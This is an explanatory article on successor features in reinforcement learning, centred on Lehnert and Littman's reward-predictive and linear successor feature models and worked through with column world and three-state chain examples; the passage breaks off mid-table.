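# Successor features as a linear prediction of future features, and how a low-dimensional latent space lets an agent generalise across states

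## States, rewards and latent vectors

Successor features are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from rewards which actions to take. For a given way of acting, they are the expected sum of the feature vectors (lists of numbers that describe a situation) the agent will encounter from now on, with later vectors counting for less. Researchers have mostly used them to transfer knowledge between tasks that differ only in their rewards.

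In *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lehnert and Littman (2020) use successor features to study what an agent must keep when it compresses a complicated input into a short vector. They conclude, roughly, that if a linear map can predict both the successor features and the next reward from the vector, then the vector also contains what the agent needs to predict rewards further ahead. The agent can then apply what it learned in one situation to others that look different but work the same way.

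### Markov decision processes

Reinforcement learning tasks are usually modelled as Markov decision processes, which consist of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. The state includes everything about the agent's situation that affects the next state and the reward. Earlier history therefore makes no further difference once the current state is known, which is the Markov assumption. When the agent takes action a in state s, it moves to state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a) and receives a reward, a number with expected value r(s, a). The discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. Lehnert and Littman allow any set of states, finite or infinite, but assume finitely many actions and bounded rewards.

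One of their examples, column world, is small enough to work out by hand. The agent stands in one cell of a 3×3 grid and can move up, down, left or right. A move into an outer wall leaves it where it is. It receives a reward of 1 whenever its next cell is in the right column, and 0 otherwise. An agent already in the right column receives 1 again if it moves up or down, or bumps into the wall on its right. Each of the nine cells is a state, but the row has no effect on current or future rewards, so only the three columns matter. *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning* (Lehnert, Littman and Frank, 2020) uses a stricter rule that rewards only the step from the centre column to the right column, and the row is irrelevant under that rule too.

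A policy π is a rule that gives the probability π(s, a) of taking action a in state s. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards that the agent collects if it starts there and follows the policy:

V^π(s) = E[ r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + … | start in s, follow π ]

Here r₁ is the reward for the first action, r₂ for the second, and so on. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the same sum when the agent takes action a first and follows π only afterwards. (Lehnert and Littman's opening definitions carry one extra factor of γ, which shrinks all values in the same proportion. Their later derivations use the form given here.)

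Everything after the first reward is itself a discounted sum of rewards that starts one step later. Splitting off the first reward therefore gives the Bellman equation, which ties the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it:

Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′)

V^π(s) = Σ_a π(s, a) Q^π(s, a)

Take an agent in column world that picks each of the four moves with probability 1/4, and let γ be 0.9. From the centre column, one move in four leads right and pays 1, one leads left, and two stay in the column. The Bellman equation for the centre is then

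V(centre) = 0.25 + 0.9 × [ 0.25 V(left) + 0.5 V(centre) + 0.25 V(right) ]

The left and right columns give two similar equations, and the three equations together have one solution. The table below lists that solution next to the values for a policy that always moves right, which is an optimal policy here. No value can exceed 10, since a reward of 1 at every step adds up to a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

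| Column | Chance that a random move pays | Value, random policy | Value, always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 2.23 | 9 |
| Centre | 1/4 | 3.23 | 10 |
| Right | 3/4 | 4.54 | 10 |

### From a table to a representation

An agent usually does not know the transition probabilities and has to learn values from experience. The simplest way is to keep a table with one entry for each state and action. SARSA, a standard learning algorithm, does this. After each step from s to s′ it moves one entry a little way towards what the step suggests:

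Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where a′ is the next action and α, the learning rate, sets the size of the correction. Suppose every entry starts at 0 and α is 0.5. The agent steps right from the top cell of the centre column and receives 1. The entry for that cell and that move rises to 0.5. The entries for the two cells below it stay at 0, although the same move would pay exactly as much there. The textbook section *RL with Generalization* puts it briefly: such a learner "memorizes, but does not generalize".

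Column world has 9 × 4 = 36 state–action pairs. An agent that has tried every move in the top row has learned something about 12 of them. The other 24 table entries still hold their initial values, because nothing in the table connects them with the 12. On a 3×3 grid the agent can visit every cell, but a self-driving car cannot visit every possible combination of sensor readings. Lehnert and Littman use the self-driving car to explain why compression matters. It should slow down when it detects the brake lights of the car ahead, whatever that car's colour.

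A representation is a function φ that assigns to every state s a list of n numbers, the latent vector φ(s), which the agent uses in place of the state. The designer fixes n, the latent dimension. In column world a natural choice is a one-hot vector, which has a single entry equal to 1 and the rest 0:

φ(s) = (1, 0, 0) for cells in the left column, (0, 1, 0) for the centre, (0, 0, 1) for the right

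This representation gives the three cells of each column the same latent vector, so the agent needs 3 × 4 = 12 action values instead of 36. When the agent steps right from the top of the centre column, it updates its estimate for the whole column, including cells it has never entered. Lehnert and colleagues describe the same effect for Q-learning, a close relative of SARSA, where an update from one transition applies to every state that shares the latent vector.

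Merging states helps only when they are alike in the respect that matters. A representation that grouped column world by row would also have three latent vectors, but it would be useless. The entry for "move right" in the top row would mix experiences with reward 0 (from the left column) and reward 1 (from the other two), and the agent could not tell which column it was in. *Reward-Predictive Clustering* (2022) notes that even a well-chosen φ keeps only what was relevant in the task where the agent learned it. If a later task depends on something else, the agent has to go back to the original states and learn a new representation.

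### Shared vectors and shared weights

A representation can carry knowledge from one state to another in two ways, and much of the later argument depends on keeping them apart.

If two states have the same vector, anything the agent computes from φ(s), such as a value, a reward or a choice of action, is the same for both, and collecting more data can't change this. In column world this is harmless, and values transfer exactly. Once the agent knows that the top left cell is worth 2.23 under the random policy, it also has the correct value for the bottom left cell.

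States with different latent vectors can still share weights. Suppose the agent estimates values as a weighted sum of the entries of the latent vector, V(s) ≈ φ(s) · v, where the weight vector v is the same for all states. With one-hot vectors, columns do not share weights, because each column uses its own entry of v. Suppose we replace the one-hot vectors with pairs (1, k), where k is 0 for the left column, 1 for the centre and 2 for the right. An agent that has learned the values 2.23 and 3.23 for the left and centre columns must have weights of about (2.23, 0.99). These weights give an estimate for the right column of 2.23 + 2 × 0.99, or about 4.22, even if the agent has never visited that column. The true value is 4.54.

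Sharing weights gives the agent a fairly good but inexact estimate for the right column without having to learn it separately. It assumes that values change linearly with the vectors, which is only approximately true in column world. More experience in the right column would not fix the error, because no pair of weights fits all three columns, and correcting the estimate for the right column would make the estimate for another column worse.

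The two mechanisms also fail differently. An agent that has merged two states by mistake cannot separate them without changing φ. When states keep distinct vectors, a poor prediction may occur only because the agent has not yet learned the weights well, and more data may fix it. It may also occur because the vectors do not suit a weighted sum, as with the pairs above.

### Reward-predictive and value-predictive representations

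What should a representation preserve? Lehnert and Littman distinguish two standards.

A representation is value-predictive for a policy π if the agent can compute that policy's values from the latent vectors with a fixed weight vector v, so that V^π(s) = φ(s) · v for every state s. Action values use one weight vector per action, with Q^π(s, a) = φ(s) · q_a. The one-hot representation of column world is value-predictive for the random policy, with v = (2.23, 3.23, 4.54).

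Whether a representation is value-predictive depends on the policy. Suppose a policy moves right in the top row and left in the other two rows. Under this policy, the top left cell is worth 9 and the bottom left cell is worth 0, but the column representation gives both cells the same vector, so it is not value-predictive for this policy. This happens because the policy depends on the row, which the latent vector does not contain. A latent policy, as the term is used here, chooses actions from the latent vector alone, so it cannot depend on the row.

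A representation is reward-predictive if the latent vector of the starting state is enough to predict the expected reward after any sequence of actions. In symbols, there must be functions g₁, g₂, g₃, … such that, for every state s, every length t and every sequence of actions,

E[ r_t | s, a₁, …, a_t ] = g_t( φ(s), a₁, …, a_t )

No policy appears in this condition. It depends only on the transitions and rewards of the task.

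Column world satisfies this condition because the next column depends only on the current column and the move, and the reward depends only on the next column. An agent that knows its starting column can therefore trace any sequence of moves on a strip of three cells and get the right rewards. In Lehnert and Littman's example, the agent starts in the left column and moves right, down, right. On the strip, it goes to the centre, stays there, and then reaches the right, with rewards 0, 0, 1, as on the full grid. The cells of a column are bisimilar, meaning that for every action they have equal expected rewards and equal probabilities of moving into each class of bisimilar states.

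A reward-predictive representation of column world needs at least three latent vectors. Moving right gives a reward of 0 from the left column and 1 from the centre, so those two columns cannot share a vector. Moving up gives a reward of 1 from the right column and 0 from the other two, so the right column needs its own vector. A representation that gives each of the nine cells its own vector is also reward-predictive, but it merges no states, a possibility that Lehnert and Littman acknowledge.

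A representation can predict a policy's values perfectly without being reward-predictive. The policy that always moves right has values of 9, 10 and 10 in the left, centre and right columns, so a representation that merged the centre and right columns would still predict them. It would not be reward-predictive, because moving up is rewarded in the right column but not in the centre. Requiring the representation to predict action values as well would reveal the difference, since moving up and then always right is worth 9 from the centre and 10 from the right column. Even then, the requirement would cover only one policy at a time.

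The reward-predictive condition concerns sequences of actions that the agent fixes in advance, whereas a policy reacts to the states that turn up. This distinction makes no difference in column world, where every move is deterministic, but it needs more care where outcomes are random. The condition also places no restriction on the functions g_t. The pairs (1, k) from the previous example are reward-predictive because they differ across the three columns, so a suitable g_t can predict the rewards from them. They are not value-predictive for the random policy, because that requires each value to be a weighted sum of the pair's entries.

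### Linear maps, norms and rank

Lehnert and Littman's main results use only predictions of this weighted-sum kind, and three terms from linear algebra recur in them.

A linear map turns one vector into another whose entries are weighted sums of the original entries, with fixed weights. The weights form a matrix M, and the result for φ(s) is written φ(s)ᵀM, where the raised T means that φ(s) is written as a row.

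The norm of a vector is its length. Lehnert and Littman take the norm of a matrix to be the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The length of φ(s)ᵀM is at most the length of φ(s) times the norm of M, so the norm of M limits how much the map can stretch a vector.

The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its rows in which no row is a weighted sum of the others. If the rank is smaller than the number of rows, the matrix maps some different vectors to the same result.

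With the one-hot representation, moving right in column world is a linear map. Its matrix has one row for each column of the grid, and each row is the latent vector of the column where the agent ends up:

| From | Row of the matrix |
|---|---|
| Left | (0, 1, 0) |
| Centre | (0, 0, 1) |
| Right | (0, 0, 1) |

The norm is √3, or about 1.73, because three entries equal 1. The rank is 2 because the last two rows are identical. They are identical because a move right leaves the agent in the right column whether it started in the centre or was already there. The expected reward for the move is also a weighted sum, φ(s) · (0, 1, 1).

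No such matrix exists for the pairs (1, k). A move right takes (1, 0) to (1, 1) and (1, 1) to (1, 2), which determines all four weights of a 2×2 matrix. That matrix sends (1, 2) to (1, 3), but the grid has no fourth column.

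## Successor features and how they predict value

The matrix for moving right in column world predicts where the agent will be after one step, but a value depends on all the later steps as well. An agent could chain one-step predictions together, but it can also directly learn the total number of times it expects to visit each state if it keeps to its policy, with later visits counting for less. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced a table of these totals, called the successor representation. He argued that an agent should generalise between two states to the extent that similar states follow them. For example, two cells on either side of a wall are neighbours on a map but can have very different successors.

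### Counting future states

Lehnert and Littman use a chain of three states, small enough to show every entry of the table. The only action takes the agent from s1 to s2, from s2 to s3, and from s3 back to s3. Only the loop at s3 gives a reward, which is 1.

Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy, with one row per starting state. The successor representation Ψ is a matrix of the same size. The entry in row s and column s̃ is the expected discounted number of visits to s̃ when the agent starts in s. It satisfies

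Ψ = I + γPΨ

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. I counts the visit the agent is making now, and γPΨ counts all visits from the next state on, discounted by one step. Moving the last term to the left gives (I − γP)Ψ = I, so Ψ = (I − γP)⁻¹. The inverse exists because γ is below 1.

For the chain with γ = 0.9, we can fill in the rows from the bottom. An agent in s3 stays there for ever, which adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 discounted visits. An agent in s2 visits s2 once and then moves to s3, so its row is one visit to s2 plus 0.9 times the s3 row. Similarly, the s1 row is one visit to s1 plus 0.9 times the s2 row.

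| Start | Visits to s1 | Visits to s2 | Visits to s3 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| s2 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| s3 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The values of the states are V = Ψr, where r lists the reward the agent receives in each state, here (0, 0, 1). If the reward moves to s2, r becomes (0, 1, 0), and the agent can compute the new values without learning anything new about the chain. They are 0.9, 1 and 0, the column of Ψ for visits to s2.

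Each row adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10, so dividing it by 10 gives probabilities. Lehnert and Littman describe these probabilities with a biased coin, which the agent tosses before each step and which tells it to continue with probability 0.9. A path that starts in s1 ends in s1 with probability 0.1, in s2 with probability 0.09 and in s3 with probability 0.81.

Some works start the count at the next state instead of the current one. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024), a review covering machine learning and neuroscience, does this, which gives the matrix M = PΨ, and attaches rewards to the state the agent enters. M and Ψ contain the same information, since Ψ = I + γM, but they suit rewards defined in different ways. In the chain, the agent gets no reward for moving from s2 to s3, only for looping at s3. A reward for entering s3 would apply to both moves, and the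 values would be 9, 10 and 10.

### From states to features

A table of visits needs one column for every state, which is out of the question for a self-driving car. Successor features replace the visits with feature vectors. For a representation φ and a policy π,

ψ^π(s, a) = E[ φ(s₁) + γ φ(s₂) + γ² φ(s₃) + … | s₁ = s, a₁ = a, then follow π ]

Successor features form a vector with as many entries as φ, and each entry is the expected discounted total of one feature. If φ is a one-hot vector with one entry per state, these totals are the expected discounted visits to each state, which make up the successor representation.

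The sum splits after its first term, just as a sum of rewards does. This gives the Bellman equation for successor features:

ψ^π(s, a) = φ(s) + γ Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s, a) Σ_{a′} π(s′, a′) ψ^π(s′, a′)

The current feature vector stands where the reward stood in the Bellman equation for values.

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, gave the method its current form. They let the features describe a whole transition, φ(s, a, s′), and assumed that the expected reward for a transition is a weighted sum of its features, r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w. The weight vector w is the same for all transitions. Writing φ₁, φ₂, … for the features of successive transitions, they obtain

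Q^π(s, a) = E[ φ₁ · w + γ φ₂ · w + γ² φ₃ · w + … ]
= E[ φ₁ + γ φ₂ + γ² φ₃ + … ] · w
= ψ^π(s, a) · w

The second line uses only the fact that w is constant, so that it can move outside the expectation.

Everything about the transitions and the policy is in ψ, and everything about the reward is in w. Barreto and colleagues give the example of an agent that makes and sells several goods, where the production line is stable but the prices change. The expected output of each good is ψ and the prices are w, so a price change only requires a new dot product.

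The features have to describe the reward, but they can be the same for different states. In the chain, let φ = (1, 0) for both s1 and s2, and φ = (0, 1) for s3. The successor features are then (1.9, 8.1) from s1, (1, 9) from s2 and (0, 10) from s3, and with w = (0, 1) they give the correct values 8.1, 9 and 10. The successor features of s1 and s2 differ even though their φ is the same, because the agent here computes ψ from the state itself. An agent that computed ψ from φ(s) alone would have to give s1 and s2 the same successor features, which matters once ψ has to be a linear map of φ.

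### When the reward depends on the action

For the factorisation Q = ψ · w, Lehnert and Littman use features ξ(s, a) of the state and action together. In their main model, however, φ describes only the state, and each action has its own reward weights w_a, so that r(s, a) = φ(s) · w_a. Because this model has no single w, the factorisation does not apply to it directly.

Column world needs the correction. With one vector per column, the reward weights are (0, 1, 1) for moving right, (0, 0, 1) for moving up or down and (0, 0, 0) for moving left. The random policy averages them to

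w̄ = (0, 0.25, 0.75)

These are the chances that a random move pays from each column. Under a policy whose action probabilities are the same in every state, the expected reward at any later step is the expected feature vector at that step times w̄. Only the action taken now is different, because it is given. The discounted features after the current step add up to ψ(s, a) − φ(s), so

Q^π(s, a) = φ(s) · w_a + (ψ^π(s, a) − φ(s)) · w̄
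= ψ^π(s, a) · w̄ + φ(s) · (w_a − w̄)

The last term corrects the pay for the current action. Under the random policy, with γ = 0.9, the discounted visits to each column are:

| Start | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 5.09 | 2.90 | 2.01 |
| Centre | 2.90 | 4.19 | 2.90 |
| Right | 2.01 | 2.90 | 5.09 |

Multiplying the rows by w̄ gives 2.23, 3.23 and 4.54, the values from the previous section. If the agent moves right from the centre column, its successor features are (0, 1, 0) plus 0.9 times the last row of the table, or (1.81, 3.61, 4.58). Their product with w̄ is 4.34, and the correction adds 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, for a total of 5.09. This agrees with the Bellman equation, which gives 1 + 0.9 × 4.54. Multiplying ψ by the weights for moving right instead of w̄ would give 8.19, because this would value every later step as a move right.

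If the action probabilities vary from state to state, the formula holds only if a single vector w̄ makes φ(s) · w̄ equal the policy's expected reward in every state. For a latent policy, such a w̄ always exists when φ(s) is one-hot, because each entry can be the average reward for its class. It may not exist for other feature vectors.

Richer features avoid the problem. If φ is a one-hot vector over the 12 pairs of column and action, a single w contains all 12 rewards. Column world needs only three features, because its reward depends only on the column the agent enters. If φ(s, a, s′) is a one-hot vector for that column, then w = (0, 0, 1). The successor features for moving right from the centre are (2.01, 2.90, 5.09), and the action value is the last entry, 5.09.

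### Learning by temporal differences

Because ψ obeys a Bellman equation, the agent can learn it in the way SARSA learns values. After a step from s to s′, with next action a′, it updates

ψ(s, a) ← ψ(s, a) + α [ φ(s) + γ ψ(s′, a′) − ψ(s, a) ]

The first two terms in the brackets are the target, and the last is the current prediction. This is temporal-difference learning, in which an estimate moves towards a target that is itself partly an estimate. Each entry of ψ updates independently of the others, so an agent with n features in effect learns n value functions, each with one feature as its reward. Barreto and colleagues point out that in principle any reinforcement learning method could learn ψ.

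Does the detour through features change what the agent learns about values? Lehnert and Littman prove that it does not when both learners are linear and see the same data. Let ξ(s, a) be a feature vector for the state and action, with r = ξ(s, a) · w. One learner estimates values directly as Q(s, a) = ξ(s, a) · θ. After each observed step it changes its weights by

θ ← θ + α δ ξ(s, a), with δ = r + γ Σ_{a′} b(s′, a′) ξ(s′, a′) · θ − ξ(s, a) · θ

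The other learner estimates successor features with a square matrix G, as ψ(s, a) = G ξ(s, a), and changes the matrix by

G ← G + α d ξ(s, a)ᵀ, with d = ξ(s, a) + γ Σ_{a′} b(s′, a′) G ξ(s′, a′) − G ξ(s, a)

The weights b(s′, a′) decide how the learners treat the next action. They are the policy's probabilities if the agent is evaluating a policy, or 1 for the best-looking action and 0 for the rest in Q-learning. (Lehnert and Littman print both differences the other way round, as prediction minus target, which would push the estimates away from their targets. The relation they state between θ and G also lacks a transpose.)

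The claim is that if θ = Gᵀw before the first step, then θ = Gᵀw after every step, so the two learners always have the same value estimates. Suppose the equality holds at some point. For any state and action,

ψ(s, a) · w = (G ξ(s, a)) · w = ξ(s, a) · (Gᵀw) = ξ(s, a) · θ

so both learners agree on every action value, and therefore on b as well, even in Q-learning. Now multiply the vector d by w. Its first term becomes ξ(s, a) · w, which is r. By the equation just shown, the other two terms become the corresponding terms of δ. Hence d · w = δ. The update changes Gᵀw by α (d · w) ξ(s, a) = α δ ξ(s, a), which is exactly the change in θ, and the equality still holds after the step.

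The proof assumes that both learners use the same learning rate and see the same sequence of transitions, and that each observed reward equals ξ(s, a) · w. If rewards are noisy and equal ξ(s, a) · w only on average, the noise affects the learner that estimates values directly but not the one that learns successor features, so their value estimates differ. Linear temporal-difference learning need not converge to an optimal solution, and by the same proof, linear learning of successor features need not either.

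Suppose that in the chain all estimates start at 0 and α = 0.5. The agent travels from s1 to s3, loops there twice, then starts again in s1 and walks to s3. Both learners now value s2 at about 0.44 and s1 at 0, because the reward has only affected value estimates as far back as s2. But the successor features of s1 are already (0.75, 0.225, 0), which reflects that s2 comes after s1. If the reward moves to s2 and the agent knows the new w, the successor-feature learner's estimate for s1 immediately becomes 0.225. The direct learner still values s1 at 0 and must take more steps to learn about the new reward.

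While the reward stays the same, successor features therefore do not speed up value learning, and they need more storage because, with m features, G has m² entries and θ has only m. In practice the agent must usually learn w too. Lehnert, Tellex and Littman (2017), in *Advantages and Limitations of using Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two approaches on a 10×10 grid with a single goal, using tables that could represent everything exactly. Both learners ended with short routes, but the successor-feature learner took longer to find them. The researchers' explanation was that it first had to learn a full reward model.

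### Value functions, one-step models and successor measures

Three other objects are easy to confuse with successor features. The table shows what each contains for an agent that starts in s1 of the chain.

| Object | Contents for s1 | Belongs to one policy? | Rewards it can evaluate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value function | 8.1 | Yes | The one it was learned with |
| Successor features (one-hot) | (1, 0.9, 8.1) | Yes | Any weighted sum of the features |
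| Successor measure | A number for every set of states, such as 9 for s2 and s3 together | Yes | Any bounded reward on states |
| One-step model | Next state s2, reward 0 | No | Any, after further computation |

A value function keeps only a total, which can hide differences between states, as it did for the centre and right columns under the policy that always moves right. Lehnert and Littman construct a task in which states A and B have equal action values under the random policy. After taking action b, an agent that repeats action a receives 0.5 per step if it started in A and 1 per step if it started in B. The best action is a in state A and b in state B, so an agent that merged the two states because their values are equal could not choose the best action in both. The successor features of A and B differ, so training a learner to predict them encourages it to keep the states apart.

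An agent can use a one-step model, which consists of the transition probabilities and rewards for every action, to make predictions about any policy, but it has to compute them. One sweep of value iteration, a standard way to do this, takes on the order of |A||S|² operations for |A| actions and |S| states, as Carvalho and colleagues note. Successor features store the expected discounted sum of future features under one policy, so that prediction is available immediately. But a change in the transitions can make several stored predictions wrong. If s2 in the chain starts to lead back to s1, only one row of the model changes, but the rows for both s1 and s2 in the successor representation become wrong. An agent that kept using them would value s1 at 8.1 when its true value is now 0.

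The complete successor representation table Ψ determines the transition matrix P under its policy, since P = (I − Ψ⁻¹)/γ. Carvalho and colleagues write that the successor representation discards information about individual transitions, which is true of a single row, because a row contains only totals. The table does not give the effect of each action separately, as P averages over the policy's actions. With fewer features than states, even the transitions under the policy may be impossible to recover.

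The successor measure extends the successor representation to spaces with infinitely many states, where counting visits to single states makes no sense. It assigns to each set of states the expected discounted number of visits to that set. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, describe how it relates to successor features. Let ρ be a distribution that covers all the states, and let m(s, a, s̃) be the density of visits to s̃ relative to ρ. Then

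ψ^π(s, a) = E[ m^π(s, a, s̃) φ(s̃) ], with s̃ drawn from ρ

Successor features are the integral of φ against the successor measure. The successor measure can be used to compute the value of any reward on states, but successor features can be used only for rewards that are linear in φ.

### Rewards outside the span of the features

The span of the features is the set of rewards that some weight vector w can produce. Barreto and colleagues say that assuming a linear reward is not restrictive, since the designer can always include the reward itself among the features. *Successor Feature Representations* (2021) instead lists the assumption as a limitation that makes the method less useful for arbitrary reward functions. Both are right, but about different situations. If the only feature is the reward of one task, w is 1 and ψ is that task's Q function. The factorisation is then exact, but it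 doesn't help with a second task that has a different reward. If an agent will face many rewards, the features have to span all of them, and the agent may not know these rewards when it learns ψ.

In the merged version of the chain, the features are (1, 0) for s1 and s2 and (0, 1) for s3, so they can express a reward in s3 exactly. If the reward moves to s2, it falls outside the span of the features, because s1 and s2 have the same features but different rewards. With equally many observations of each state, the least-squares fit is w = (0.5, 0).

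| State | True value, reward in s2 | ψ · w |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| s2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| s3 | 0 | 0 |

The successor features are still exact, so the whole error comes from the reward. The estimates rank s1 above s2, although s2 has the higher true value.

If the fitted reward is never off by more than ε, the value estimate is off by at most ε/(1 − γ), because value is a discounted sum of rewards. Here ε is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, so the limit is 5. The actual error is far smaller because the agent soon leaves the two states where the fit is bad. Di Ventura and colleagues bound the loss when the agent chooses its actions from such estimates, and their bound multiplies the reward error by 2/(1 − γ), which is 20 here.

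They also computed the errors exactly for a grid of four rooms with 104 cells, where each feature marked one block of cells. Adding features made the blocks smaller and eventually reduced the reward error to zero. The successor-feature agent's total error did not fall to zero, because the agent could choose only among a fixed number of stored policies. It did so through generalised policy improvement, which takes the best action that any of the policies suggests. As the features covered more possible tasks, the loss from lacking a suitable policy grew.

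### Successor features of the wrong policy

Even when the reward is in the span of the features and the successor features are exact, ψ · w is the value of the policy that ψ was learned for, which may be a poor policy for the new task. Suppose the agent in the chain can also choose to stay in s2. While the reward is in s3, the agent should walk on to s3, and with one-hot features its successor features from s1 are (1, 0.9, 8.1). If each step in s2 gives a reward of 1 instead, these successor features give s1 a value of 0.9, which is correct for an agent that walks on. An agent that stays in s2 would get 9, but its successor features are (1, 9, 0), and changing w does not turn the old successor features into these.

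The old successor features still help the agent find the better policy. In s2, staying for one step and then walking on has the successor features (0, 1, 0) + 0.9 × (0, 1, 9) = (0, 1.9, 8.1), which gives a value of 1.9. Walking on immediately has a value of 1, so an agent that picks the better action will stay. If it always stays, the value of staying is 10, but the agent has to learn ψ again to find this out.

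Lehnert, Tellex and Littman make the same point with two tasks that have the same transitions but differ in two rewards. The best action changes in one state, which is enough to change the successor features of the state before it. They conclude that successor features from an old task can only serve as a starting point in the search for the optimal policy in a new one.

The experiments on the 10×10 grid fit this account. When the start and the goal moved by one cell every 400 episodes, the successor-feature learner recovered much faster than a learner of Q values, and it did better with its old ψ than when it started from scratch. The optimal routes in these tasks were nearly the same. When the goal rotated through the four corners every 100 episodes, the successor-feature learner still averaged 34.5 steps per episode, compared with 99.5 for the Q learner. After each change, though, both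 learners went back to choosing actions at random and gradually reduced the randomness, which gave the successor-feature learner time to adjust.

In another run with changing goals, the agent picked a random action 30% of the time throughout. It learned the first task in 400 episodes but failed on the next, reaching the 200-step limit in every episode. When a reward similar to the original came back, it solved the task easily with its old weights. This pattern doesn't establish why the agent failed, because the run had a much tighter step limit than the successful one (200 steps instead of 4,000), and an agent that explores little may never find the new goal and so never learn the new w.

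Another response to the problem is to compute the set of successor features that all possible policies achieve from each state, as Brantley, Mehri and Gordon (2021) do in *Successor Feature Sets*. In a 3×3 grid with two features, the set for one of the cells is a polygon with five corners, and each corner gives the successor features of a policy that is optimal from that cell for some reward. For a new w, the agent only has to find the point in the set where ψ · w is largest. The method requires an accurate model of the environment, and Brantley and colleagues say their implementation does not scale to large, unknown environments.

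## Predicting successor features with a linear map

The factorisation Q = ψ · w makes values linear in the successor features, but it does not specify how the agent gets ψ(s, a). The agent could look it up in a table with one row per state, or compute it with a neural network that takes the whole state as input.

Lehnert and Littman add a demand on ψ itself. For every action a there has to be one n×n matrix F_a such that, in every state s,

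φ(s)ᵀ F_a ≈ ψ^π(s, a)

A linear map must be able to predict the discounted sum of all later latent vectors from the current state's latent vector alone. The matrices F_a, which make this prediction, and the reward weights w_a together form a linear successor feature model. The policy π must be a latent policy, and in most of the analysis it picks every action with equal probability.

The merged chain from the previous section fails this condition, although its values are exactly ψ · w. States s1 and s2 share a latent vector but have different successor features, and no matrix can map one vector to two different results. One-hot vectors with an entry for every state always satisfy the condition, because row s of F_a can be ψ(s, a), but they do not compress the state space.

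Other work had computed ψ from the same features that it sums. *A neurally plausible model learns successor representations in partially observable environments* (2019) does this with weights learned by temporal differences, as does the linear learner G from the previous section. Both fit the map to whatever features they are given. Lehnert and Littman instead look for a φ that makes the map accurate, using a training loss that a later section describes.

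In one setting the map is exact without any search. Brantley and colleagues consider agents that receive only clues about the state and keep a vector q of probabilities, one for each state the agent might be in. If an agent is in the left column with probability 0.3 and in the centre with probability 0.7, its expected future features are 0.3 times the left column's successor features plus 0.7 times the centre's. So each policy that chooses actions based on the observations it receives has a matrix A^π with ψ = A^π q. Since q has one entry per state, this does not yet shorten the description. A linear successor feature model uses one vector φ(s), ideally short, both as the input to the map and as the features whose future it predicts.

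### The linear action model

To see when such a matrix exists, it helps to start from predictions one step ahead. A linear action model has a matrix M_a and a weight vector w_a for each action, with

φ(s)ᵀ M_a ≈ E[ φ(s′) | s, a ] and φ(s)ᵀ w_a ≈ r(s, a)

The matrix for moving right in column world, whose rows are (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1), is such an M_a. To predict the reward at step t of a fixed action sequence, the agent multiplies one matrix after another and finishes with a weight vector:

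E[ r_t | s, a₁, …, a_t ] ≈ φ(s)ᵀ M_{a₁} ⋯ M_{a_{t−1}} w_{a_t}

For the sequence right, down, right from the left column, the first move changes the latent vector from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0), and the move down leaves it unchanged. The weights for moving right are (0, 1, 1), so the predicted third reward is 1, which is correct.

Linearity matters when transitions are random. After one step the agent has only an expected latent vector, which may not be the vector of any state. A linear map applied to the expected vector gives the expectation of the mapped vectors, so the agent can predict further steps by multiplying by the same matrix again. With a nonlinear map it would have to track the whole distribution over next vectors.

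### From one model to the other

Suppose a linear action model is exact and the policy picks actions uniformly at random. Write M̄ and F̄ for the averages of the M_a and F_a over the actions. If the agent is about to act at random in s′, its expected successor features are φ(s′)ᵀF̄. The Bellman equation for successor features then becomes

ψ(s, a)ᵀ = φ(s)ᵀ + γ E[ φ(s′)ᵀ F̄ | s, a ]
= φ(s)ᵀ + γ E[ φ(s′)ᵀ | s, a ] F̄
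= φ(s)ᵀ ( I + γ M_a F̄ )

The second line moves the constant matrix F̄ outside the expectation, and the third uses the action model. The matrix in the last line does not depend on s, so it can serve as F_a:

F_a = I + γ M_a F̄

Averaging both sides over the actions gives F̄ = I + γM̄F̄, which has the same form as the equation for the successor representation, and hence

F̄ = (I − γM̄)⁻¹

The inverse exists if the latent vectors are bounded and n of them are linearly independent. In that case φ(s)ᵀM̄ᵏ is the expected latent vector after k random moves, which cannot grow without limit, and the discounted sum I + γM̄ + γ²M̄² + … converges. (With fewer than n independent vectors, several different matrices make the same predictions, and the agent can use any of them.)

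*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives the corresponding formula for the usual framework, Ψ = (I − γP)⁻¹Φ, where the rows of Φ are the feature vectors of all states. The matrix to invert, I − γP, has one row per state, so for column world it is 9×9, while I − γM̄ is 3×3. If the linear action model is exact, ΦF̄ gives the same successor features as this formula.

With one-hot vectors and γ = 0.9, the average transition matrix of column world is

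| From | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Centre | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Right | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Inverting I − 0.9M̄ gives F̄ with rows (5.09, 2.90, 2.01), (2.90, 4.19, 2.90) and (2.01, 2.90, 5.09), which are the discounted visits to each column from the previous section. An agent that moves right from the left column counts one visit to the left column and continues from the centre. Its successor features are (1, 0, 0) + 0.9 × (2.90, 4.19, 2.90) = (3.61, 3.77, 2.61). The full matrix for moving right is

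| Start | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 3.61 | 3.77 | 2.61 |
| Centre | 1.81 | 3.61 | 4.58 |
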